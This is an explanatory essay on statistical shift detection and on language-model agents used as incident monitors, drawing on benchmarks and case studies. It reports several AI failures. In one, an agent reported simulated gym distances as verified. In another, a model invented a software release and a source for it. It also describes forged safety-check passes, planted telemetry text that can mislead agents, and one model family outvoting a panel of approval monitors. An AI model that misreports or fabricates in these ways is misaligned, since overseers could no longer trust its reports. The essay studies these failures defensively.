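A detector can score a photo by its distance from the nearest training photos, or by how little confidence the model has in its best guess. To set the threshold for flagging a photo, the operator runs the detector on photos of good parts and picks a score that only 1% of them exceed.

Conformal methods do this by ranking. If $n$ photos of good parts serve as a reference, the new photo gets a p-value

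$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference photos scoring at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If 4 of 999 reference photos score at least as high as the new photo, $p$ is 0.005. The detector flags any photo with a $p$ of 0.01 or less, which happens at most 1% of the time for a photo from the same process as the reference photos. This guarantee requires the photos to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

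If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 parts a day, it produces about 100 false flags. If one of those parts is cracked and the detector always catches it, only about one flag in 101 is correct.

Now suppose that a firmware update raises the rate from 1 flag in 100 photos to 9 in 100. A single flag is nine times as likely with the new firmware as without it. If firmware faults affect one day in 1,000, one flag leaves the odds at about 111 to 1 against a fault. The operator has to count flags over many photos. For a batch of 100, the binomial distribution gives these probabilities:

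| Flags needed for an alarm | False alarm in a normal batch | Alarm in a batch after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 0.34% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 89.5% |

With 100 batches a day, setting the alarm at five flags in a batch produces a false alarm about every three days, and setting it at six produces one about every 19 days. Either threshold would probably catch the update within the first full batch, which takes less than 15 minutes to collect.

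### Comparing two batches

The table assumes that the operator knows the normal rate exactly, but usually they have only an earlier batch to compare with. A two-sample test calculates how often two batches from the same source would differ at least as much as these do.

Fisher's exact test does this for counts. Suppose 100 photos from before the update contain one flag and 100 from after it contain nine. If the update changed nothing, the ten flags are scattered at random over the 200 photos. The chance that nine or ten of them fall in the new batch is

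$$\frac{\binom{100}{9}\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}} \approx 0.0092.$$

Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 1.8%. The evidence is much weaker than it appears in the previous table, because one flag in 100 photos is a poor estimate of the normal rate. If the earlier batch had 1,000 photos and ten flags, the probability would fall to about one in 78,000. The factory already has those photos, so using a larger reference batch would take almost no extra work.

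The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses all the information in the scores, while counting flags discards most of it. For every possible score, the test compares the share of each batch that falls below that score, then takes the largest gap. With two batches of 100 photos, a gap of about 19 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The test can detect a change even if the update makes every photo only slightly odder and pushes few past the flag threshold. But if the largest gap is only the eight points between 1% and 9%, each batch needs about 580 photos for that gap to be significant.

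A photo has far too many pixels to compare one by one, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares ways of shrinking the data first. Across the simulated shifts, passing the inputs through an already trained classifier and running two-sample tests on its outputs worked best.

### Testing after every input

An operator who tests every batch has to wait for each one to fill and will eventually get a false alarm. One way to limit false alarms is to set the alarm threshold using streams with no shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which covers models that screen text for harmful content, ran 50 such streams, recorded the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. That percentile depends on the two or three most extreme streams, so the true false-alarm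 rate is uncertain.

Another remedy treats the test as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each photo that it will be flagged. In the factory example, a flag multiplies the wealth by 0.09/0.01 = 9, and a photo without a flag multiplies it by 0.91/0.99, or about 0.919. On normal data the average multiplier is

$$0.01 \times 9 + 0.99 \times 0.919 = 1,$$

so the gambler cannot expect to get richer. A process with this property is a martingale. Ville's inequality states that such a wealth, which never goes below zero, has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value. The alarm rule follows directly:

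$$\text{raise an alarm when } M_t \geq c,$$

where $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ photos. With $c = 100$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs and however often the operator looks.

If the gambler starts when the update arrives, three flags within the first 26 photos are enough for an alarm, or four within the first 53. After the update, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.121 per photo on average, so reaching exactly 100 would take an average of $\ln 100 / 0.121 \approx 38$ photos. The wealth jumps ninefold at each flag and usually overshoots that threshold, so the average wait is between 38 and 56 photos. At seven photos a minute, the operator would know within about eight minutes on average.

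These odds require the gambler to know that the rate will rise to 9%. A conformal test martingale needs no such forecast, because it bets on the p-values themselves. For exchangeable data, conformal p-values with ties broken at random are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Any bet whose multiplier averages 1 over that range is therefore fair. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use

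$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1, and spread the wealth over the three. With $\epsilon = -1$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The price of such a general bet is speed. If the firmware update produces the extra flags but leaves the other photos looking normal, even the best fixed $\epsilon$ needs more than 500 photos to reach a wealth of 100.

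Both kinds of bet fail when the inputs are not exchangeable. If the camera took ten photos of every part, one cracked part could produce ten flags in a row, and the third flag would set off the alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library, treats a sustained run of small p-values as a sign that the process has changed, but this is right only if the photos in the run are separate pieces of evidence.

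### Changes that come late

The gambler also loses money while nothing is wrong. In the factory example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.061 per normal photo. If the update arrives after 1,000 normal photos, the logarithm has fallen by 61, and the gambler needs about 500 extra photos to win that back.

Prinster and colleagues offer a version that adds up the gains of many gamblers, one starting at each earlier moment, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches $c$. Its guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that a false alarm takes at least $c$ inputs on average. With $c$ set to 20,000, or two days of production, it would detect the firmware update in fewer than 100 photos on average.

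Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, kept the stronger guarantee. They divide the starting wealth among gamblers who begin betting at different times and hold cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, and their only disadvantage is a small share of the wealth. This lowers the logarithm of their starting wealth by roughly the logarithm of the number of normal inputs, or 6.9 after 1,000 photos. The factory would need about 57 extra photos instead of 500. Liu and colleagues prove that no test with the same guarantee can avoid a delay that grows with this logarithm. In experiments on synthetic data and artificially corrupted photos, their method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales when 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples came first.

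Another weakness of standard conformal martingales is that they rank each input against everything seen so far. As photos taken with the new firmware join the reference, later ones look less and less unusual. Liu and colleagues therefore compare every input with a fixed reference, as does *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026).

A fixed reference creates a shared error of its own. If the reference photos are slightly unusual, every later p-value is off in the same direction, and the gambler can keep winning on normal data. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, apply a penalty to each bet to account for this uncertainty. In its simplest form, at 95% confidence, the penalty for 1,000 reference photos is 0.043. The firmware update lowers the average p-value only from 0.50 to 0.46, which is less than the penalty, so the factory would need several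 thousand reference photos to detect it. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* avoids a penalty by calculating the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones.

### New steel or a faulty camera

None of these tests shows whether the parts or the camera changed. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, gives a short proof that a test on a single measurement stream can do no better than chance at telling a rise in the true value from an equal rise in the instrument's bias, because both produce the same readings. The three water instruments that all read four degrees high presented the same problem.

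The choice matters because the usual response to a shift is to retrain the model on recent data. That is sensible if the supplier has changed the steel. If the camera is faulty, it teaches the model to treat bad photos as normal. Four kinds of evidence can help to separate the two:

| Evidence | Suggests new steel | Suggests a faulty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved | Parts from the new delivery, on every camera | Parts of all kinds, on the updated cameras only |
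| Whether they moved together | Related measurements change by plausible amounts | Everything from one device or table changes at the same moment |
| A second feed | The scale also registers a different weight | The scale registers no change |
| Outcomes | Hand inspectors find different defects | Hand inspectors find what they always did |

Any of these can mislead. New steel of the same weight would not change the scale reading, and a firmware update that reached every camera at once would leave no unaffected cameras for comparison. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) also warns that drift in only one subset of the data can come either from how staff collect that data or from a real change in the process that produces it.

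Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of guessing the wrong cause for a change in the data. Their example is a model predicting which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can drop because people listen less, or because a failed join, the step that matches customers to their listening records, fills the gaps with zeros. People who really listen less are more likely to leave, but customers whose records went missing are not. A language-model agent that read the same faulty table through a tool would see the same zeros.

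The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using current labels. One estimator assumes the customers changed and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. Another assumes the records changed and treats new records as altered versions of old ones. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What actually changed | Assuming no change | Assuming customers changed | Assuming records changed |
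|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong source was worse than ignoring the shift. When both things happened at once, ignoring the shift was the best of the three options.

Leest and colleagues propose getting the missing information from the data pipeline, which can record whether each join succeeded, how old a snapshot is and which software version computed a value. A rise in failed joins shows that the feed changed, and the monitor measures any change in the customers from features that the join does not touch. The researchers reproduce both changes on old data with known outcomes and test the model on that data. For the music service with missing data, the method cut the average error in F1 from 0.11 to 0.07. It usually performed best across fifteen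 datasets.

The faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that the monitor had already identified them. In a twelve-week example with five faults, the method also missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

Klymenko tested the effect of adding a second feed. A program with fixed rules had to classify the cause of 2,942 simulated events in a tank and a heated vessel as a real change, an instrument fault or corrupted data. With one measurement, it was right about 91.2% of the events it detected. It did well on stuck or repeated values and on jumps faster than the tank's pump could produce. But it classified slow sensor drift, where the proof applies, as an instrument fault in only 2 of 207 cases. With a second sensor measuring how fast the true quantity was changing, it got 198 of 213 drift cases right, and its overall accuracy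 rose to 99.0%.

Faults in the first sensor never affected the simulated second sensor, which a factory cannot count on. Klymenko also wrote both the program and the benchmark. When he inserted the same faults into recordings from a real water rig, without a second sensor, detection fell from 96.3% to 80.8%, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour.

Other methods compare inputs with outcomes. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, points out that a detector that monitors only the model's errors attributes every alarm to concept drift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, while one that monitors only the inputs can never detect concept drift. WATCH runs one martingale on the inputs and another on the model's errors. If both raise an alarm, it diagnoses an input shift too severe to adapt to. If only the error martingale does, it diagnoses concept drift.

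A broken feed fits neither diagnosis. A failed join changes the inputs and breaks their link with the outcomes, so both martingales could raise an alarm, and WATCH would report an extreme but real change in customers. If the program that records outcomes failed instead, only the error martingale would raise an alarm, and WATCH would diagnose concept drift.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) test the inputs for corruption before a drift detector uses them. They check for frozen values, missing values, unusual averages and scrambled order. Suppose a temperature moves evenly between 0 and 30 degrees over a day. If a fault shuffles the readings, their average and spread stay the same, but the typical step from one reading to the next rises from a fraction of a degree to ten degrees.

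The system does not retrain while its inputs look corrupt. On a stream deliberately corrupted to test this behavior, it did return to its earlier model, but it scored worse than policies that simply retrained. This may be partly because retraining carried little penalty in many of the settings tested. Across 13 streams, no policy ranked significantly differently from the system's own.

### Harmless changes

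Critics of shift detection object that most shifts do no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, reports that the models' accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points on four datasets, which covered hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records. Five standard shift detectors still told the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random new example as odder than a random old one. The 4.84-point limit comes from a statistical bound for 1,280 samples, though, so "harmless" here includes losses that a hospital might care about.

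WATCH adapts to changes in the inputs. A second model learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and the monitor uses it to give more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs. It raises an alarm only if the errors still look wrong after this correction. On survey data about medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild shift after 500 of 3,000 inputs and repeated the test 200 times. The prediction intervals still contained the true value at least the intended 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH's weighted martingale did not. On photos, the standard martingale reacted to slight changes in brightness, while the weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level.

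The weighted version lost almost no speed. When the link between inputs and outcomes changed, it needed 116 to 190 inputs on average to detect the change, depending on the dataset. An earlier test that tracked the errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, needed 537 to 803. The gap was smaller with the looser guarantee on the average time between false alarms. The weighted version then needed 102 to 156 inputs, and the earlier approach, checking after every input, needed 111 to 193. The two were about equally fast on one dataset, but on another the earlier approach took about a third longer. The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out an assumption that one of its main theorems needs. Prinster and colleagues have corrected this and state that the experiments are unaffected.

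In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that raises an alarm only when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in both figures.

This needs true labels, which are expensive, so a second model labels most of the inputs and a few true labels correct its mistakes. If the second model finds 8% errors on the inputs without true labels, and finds 7% on the others when the true rate is 10%, the estimate is 8 + (10 − 7) = 11%. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 inputs without true labels per step. In a test on a language model answering questions, they introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came around step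 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a lower chance would have delayed the alarm further.

The average since deployment is also slow to reflect late changes. Suppose a model's error jumps from 5% to 25% after 1,000 steps, and the tolerance is a rise of five points. The average takes another 334 steps to pass 10%, even if the monitor measures it perfectly. A monitor that averaged only recent steps would react sooner.

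Some methods work without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to check. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting deliberately manipulated images, suggests a test that raises an alarm only when the shift exceeds an acceptable range, which someone still has to choose.

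A monitor that has to tell a broken feed from a real change can miss the broken feed if its alarms are based only on lost accuracy. In week 6 of the music-service illustration, the join that supplies customers' profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little, so an accuracy alarm would probably have missed the fault. The outcomes needed to measure accuracy also arrived 37 days late. A simple count of failed joins revealed the fault the same week.

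## Language-model agents as monitors

The count of failed joins exposed the music service's broken feed because someone had kept that count and looked at it. A language-model agent can look for such evidence itself. It runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a query or command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. In principle, an agent could therefore tell a shared failure from an observation failure as an engineer would, by checking from somewhere else.

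### An agent on call

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, describes how these agents are meant to work. The agent picks the query most likely to distinguish between competing explanations and continues to consider several of them as it reads the results. It then proposes an action, along with the evidence for it, the approval it needs and a way to undo it.

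Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a working monitoring agent built by the team that runs the company's automated testing of new code. Fixed rules raise the alerts. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, compares each alert with written criteria and decides whether to wake the engineer on call. For a serious incident, a coordinating agent starts several subagents that each examine a different source, such as the logs, the dashboards or the record of code changes. The coordinator combines their findings into a report with a likely cause. The fix is most often a code change, which an engineer reviews before release. Afterwards the agent checks the measurements again and records what happened in a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of each new investigation.

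In one case, about 44 tests on a new service stopped running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a configuration setting that morning, and judged it safe to turn the setting off again. A colleague did so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. This is the same grouping argument as in the example of the 100 servers, but here the attribute that all the silent tests shared was a recent change. According to Anthropic, the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The article, which promotes a product, says that the agent is sometimes wrong at first but does not give its error rate.

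A shared failure or an observation failure can mislead such an agent at every step. For the 100 servers, the risks would look like this:

| Step | If the servers share a cause | If the telemetry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the alert | The alert names only server 17, so the agent looks for a fault in server 17 | Nothing is wrong except the alert |
| Query the telemetry | The log store sits behind the same dead switch, and queries fail | An empty or old answer passes for a normal one |
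| Form a diagnosis | A symptom that all the servers show looks like the cause | The model explains false readings as if they were true |
| Act | New servers receive the same bad update | Healthy servers go down |
| Call a person | The paging service has failed too | The engineer reads the agent's summary and not the readings |
| Check and record | The wrong cause enters the file of lessons and steers the next diagnosis | The same false readings confirm that the repair worked |

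### A lost cache that looked like heavy traffic

Engineers disagree about whether agents should be first responders. Palcuie, whose job is to keep Claude running, is one of the doubters, but he said in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, that Claude was better than any person at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, errors were rising on Anthropic's servers. Claude traced them to a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, and those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created with the same email pattern. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said that he would have filed a software bug and looked no further.

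Palcuie found Claude much less reliable at working out causes. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, the servers store intermediate results in a cache. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, with no computing power set aside for the work. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Whenever he asked Claude about a graph like this, it answered that traffic had risen and that he should add servers. He corrected it six or seven times. Putting the explanation into its standing instructions helped with lost caches, but he said it still confused correlation with cause in other situations.

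Both explanations predict the same graph, so a model cannot tell from the graph which is right, however well it reads it. Counting customers' requests where they first arrive might separate the two, since a rush of customers would raise that count and a lost cache would not. An agent can check that count in seconds, but only if it doubts its first answer. Palcuie also worried that a new member of the team would probably accept the capacity explanation at once. His talk is one engineer's recollection, and he did not count how often Claude got the cause right. But he has unlimited use of the model, works beside the people who train it, and said that he wants it to succeed at this job.

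### Ten faults in AgentChaosBench

Researchers can measure diagnosis more exactly by injecting known faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgentChaosBench, a benchmark in which the system being diagnosed is a group of agents rather than a cloud service. The researchers ran five applications, including one that turns questions into database queries and one that writes books. In each, three to five agents pass work to one another and call tools. They recorded a trace of every run, listing each step with its duration, status and output.

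They then injected ten types of fault at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model, a safety check or another agent. In some runs a tool failed outright, or one agent's request to another timed out. In others a reply came about 15 seconds late, a call was repeated, or a request went to the wrong tool or agent. Other faults altered a tool's output, gave a model an oversized response, or changed a safety check's refusal into a pass. They used five inputs for each application and condition, for a total of 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones.

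Each detector read one trace without being told whether it contained a fault, then ranked the most likely of eleven answers (the ten faults and "no fault"). Random guessing would rank the right answer first about 9% of the time. The four local detectors, open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ranked it first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a much stronger commercial model, did so in 24.8% (62 of 250). It named both the fault and the component responsible in 22% of the runs where the fault had a location.

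Results vary widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The table gives the number of runs, out of 25 of each type, in which a detector named the right fault among its first three answers. The last row counts normal runs that the detector recognised as normal.

| Condition | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | 25 | 24 |
| Request between agents times out | 20 | 23 |
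| Slow reply from an agent | 13 | 7 |
| Slow reply from a tool | 9 | 11 |
| Repeated call | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response | 1 | 0 |
| Altered tool output | 5 | 4 |
| Forged pass from a safety check | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | 24 | 22 |

More than half of DeepSeek's successes came from the two faults that leave an explicit error message. It almost never recognised a repeated call, although the trace showed how many times each call had occurred. Every run with this fault contains at least three identical calls, so a one-line rule would catch them all. The rule would also raise false alarms, because one run with an oversized response contains 1,591 identical, harmless checks of a queue. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector for future work.

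DeepSeek reported a fault in 3 of the 25 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 12%. At that rate, if one run in 100 were faulty, 1,000 runs would produce about 119 false alarms and at most ten true ones. A sample of 25 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate of 4%, Qwen3-14B's result, would produce about 40 false alarms.

The researchers also gave three of the local detectors a second trace, from a normal run of the same input. The share of faults that a detector named in its first three answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for the smallest detector and 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose by 55 points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools, faults that a detector can find by comparing sizes or durations directly. The second trace made altered outputs slightly harder to recognise, and it did not help with the forged pass, because the check had also returned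 a pass in the normal run. Monitors of real services seldom have a normal run of the same request. They could compare with last week's traffic instead, but distribution shift would make that comparison less clear.

AgentChaosBench injects one fault per run, so it cannot show how a model handles several components failing from one cause. Its closest equivalent to an observation failure is an altered tool output, where everything appears to work but the data are false. DeepSeek recognised this fault in 4 of 25 runs.

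### What the incident benchmarks measure

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark covering cloud services, tests whether a model can find the root causes of 335 failures in three business systems from more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. According to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, an answer earns a point only if every element is correct. In January 2025 an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.34%. LLM Stats lists a score of 34.9% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

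A model can also reach the right answer by luck, so a later version, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the chain of events between the cause and the symptoms. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents identified a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified chain only 61.5% of the time. At least 19% of the correct answers therefore had no verified chain. An agent that always blamed the latest release would often be right, but it would also blame a healthy release whenever the telemetry broke.

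*ITBench* (Jha et al.) contains 102 scenarios based on the work of IT departments. Agents resolved 11.4% of those that involved keeping services running. *ITBench-AA*, released by Artificial Analysis and IBM in May 2026, uses the same data to test whether models can diagnose incidents in Kubernetes clusters by reading logs and tracing dependencies. Even the strongest models scored below 50% at release.

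AIOpsLab also tests later stages of an incident. *RIVA* (2026) describes it as an open-source framework from Microsoft Research that sets up small cloud services, injects faults and exports the telemetry. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, the best agent scored 100% for detecting an incident, 60% for locating it, 83% for diagnosing it and 67% for repairing it. A plain GPT-4 with access to a command line scored 69%, 62%, 41% and 27%. The leading entries use GPT-4, which is now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

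Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software, reports far higher scores on its own benchmark, *RCA Bench*. There, 24 models score above 90%, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 100%. Every model receives the same data and the same command line. A company's own benchmark is weaker evidence than an independent one, and cases that nearly every model solves may be much easier than those in OpenRCA.

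None of the headline scores distinguishes shared failures from local faults. OpenRCA and ITBench-AA begin with an incident that really happened, so neither measures whether a model would recognise a healthy service with broken telemetry. AIOpsLab tests detection, but its leaderboard has no column for false alarms. AgentChaosBench does include runs in which nothing is wrong, but only 25.

Using a stronger model may not remove reasoning errors. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites an analysis that tested five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone did not remove them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 48,000 simulated failures and six open models, that identified 16 recurring reasoning errors.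 Some of these errors predicted whether the final answer would be correct, so a program that read the reasoning could catch some wrong diagnoses before anyone acted on them.

### When an error message becomes a story

Benchmarks give agents genuine telemetry, but in a running system an agent may receive an error message where it expects data. Wu (2026) studied this problem in *When Errors Become Narratives*, using a personal assistant that he built and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect notes and articles, summarise them with language models and send him the results by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while all the automatic checks still reported success.

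In one of them, a malformed character in text collected from the web caused a request to a language model to fail, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that the program used for its results, so error messages filled the store where the next step expected summaries of notes. That step asked a language model to find themes across the notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website that hosts AI models, although no crisis had occurred. The system sent this analysis to Wu as a routine digest. Sending the log messages to a separate channel, a change of a few characters, stopped the errors from spreading in this way.

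In another incident, a monitoring program raised an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When Wu asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the model replied that it had received the stale alert as a task and told him to give a background program full access to his disk.

Two more false reports had different causes. In one, the call to the model failed, but a simple script assembled leftover headings into something that resembled a weekly review, and a status file recorded that the model had run. In the other, a model received an accurate but unlabeled list of research papers as background. It concluded that Wu's project must have released a new version, announced the release and invented a source for it.

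Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than a gray failure, because the person gets a convincing report of something that did not happen instead of no warning. An on-call agent would get the error message from a telemetry query. If the log store returns "access denied" and a script passes that text on as if it were the log, the model may diagnose an attack.

Some of Wu's incidents were observation failures in the diagnostic tools themselves. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. Several of the programs he used to investigate lacked permission to access the disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before he found the refusals in the operating system's log, and his tools now label refusals as such. He also found 67 automatic checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. During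 a nine-hour outage of the program that delivers messages, three alarms failed, one of them because a filter for quiet hours blocked every channel, including the one for emergencies.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 tests caught almost none, partly because a problem that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu examined 15 of the incidents afterwards. None of his automatic checks would have fully prevented any of them, but the checks he added later would catch a repeat of 13. These findings come from one system with one user. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper.

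### Evidence that no agent used

Wu's models received false data, but in other failures the agents had the correct information and ignored it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. They recorded where the error entered each run, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and what the agents did next.

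The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, most often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicted it before the run failed. In 41 of these runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

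Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the mistaken belief. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so they soon returned to the same loop. Palcuie similarly found that Claude would accept his correction about one graph and then make the same kind of mistake with another.

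Wang and colleagues also found an observation failure in one of the collections. In 26 of its 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter returned an error that stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to blame a component for a fault in the test equipment.

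A separate copy of Claude annotated each run, and the study includes no check of Claude's agreement with human annotators. In the runs that had an earlier human label for the step where an error entered, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time, although the two labels answer slightly different questions. All the runs had failed, so the study does not show how often successful agents also ignore contradicting evidence. The tasks were answering questions and writing programs in isolated test environments, so the 72% may not carry over to monitoring live services.

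### Monitors with the same model

Taking a vote among several unreliable agents helps only if their errors are independent. Agents built on the same base model share its errors, so the model is a coupling factor, like a maintenance procedure shared by two valves.

For example, three agents may each judge whether forty silent servers are really down, and each may be wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together in

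$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8% of cases. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a blind spot in the shared model, which misleads all three at once in 5% of cases. Each agent must then be wrong in about 5.3% of the remaining cases to keep its total at 10%, and the majority is wrong in

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (3 \times 0.053^2 \times 0.947 + 0.053^3) \approx 0.058,$$

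or 5.8% of cases. A hundred agents would still be wrong at least 5% of the time. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 700 cases, but with the shared blind spot it is wrong about once in 17.

None of the five detectors in AgentChaosBench recognised the forged pass in more than one of 25 runs. Even pooled, their lists of three would have included the right answer in at most 3 runs. A common model family cannot fully explain these shared errors, because one of the five came from a different company from the other four. The trace did not show that the request should have failed the check, so adding more detectors that read the same trace would not have helped. A panel of different models therefore also needs different evidence, just as a second monitor would add little if it read the same table of heartbeats.

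Running the same model twice does not give independent opinions either, even when the answers differ. When the researchers repeated DeepSeek's test, its first choice changed in 48% of the runs, while its overall accuracy stayed within about a point. A single diagnosis is therefore partly chance, but averaging repeated runs would still miss the faults that the model never recognises.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, uses a theory from distributed computing that describes which sets of monitors can fail together, not only how many. In the experiment, twelve small open models from four families had to approve or refuse payments. The same idea applies to an order to restart forty servers. Suppose that five agents judge the order, three from family A, one from B and one from C, and that only one family errs at a time. Under majority rule, family A can push through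 a bad restart alone. If the rule instead requires approval from at least two families, no single family can force a bad restart or block a good one, because the other two can still approve it. With only two families, no such rule exists, because requiring both to approve lets either one block a good restart, and requiring only one lets either force a bad one.

An outsider can create a shared error on purpose, since text planted in logs or other telemetry can mislead several agents that read it.

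An outage of one model also stops every agent that uses it. If the on-call agent and the service it watches both depend on Claude, a Claude outage disables the agent when engineers need it. According to his conference biography, Palcuie has this problem in his own job, which includes fixing Claude without its help.

### Remedies

Most remedies for Wu's kind of failure are changes outside the model. He now keeps log messages separate from data, removes alerts before they can enter the chat history, and labels the source of each text a model receives. His shared instructions also forbid specific fabrications that have occurred before. In one job, the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92% after these changes. He tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch, which is how he discovered the empty checks.

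*EviRCA* (2026) describes a design in which fixed code finds and extracts the abnormal signals and the model does only the final reasoning, on the grounds that an agent exploring raw telemetry freely is expensive and unstable. AgentChaosBench supports the point about cost, since processing its 275 runs with DeepSeek cost $16.45 with the full traces and $1.91 with a compact version, at about the same accuracy. But *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that a model with general tools and no special design for diagnosis already beats purpose-built agents on the OpenRCA and RCAEval benchmarks. Both results can hold if compact evidence helps and a rigid order of investigation hurts. When the task is to tell apart the causes of an alarm, fixed code extracts only the signals its author expected, while a free agent may stop at the first plausible explanation.

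Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of their 95 failed runs. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the restored agent would follow again. They based these judgements on written records, and nobody reran the agents with a reviewer in place. Palcuie's team uses a measure that takes less work for its incident reports. Claude marks any statement it is unsure of, and the team does not treat a report as official until people have resolved every marked statement.

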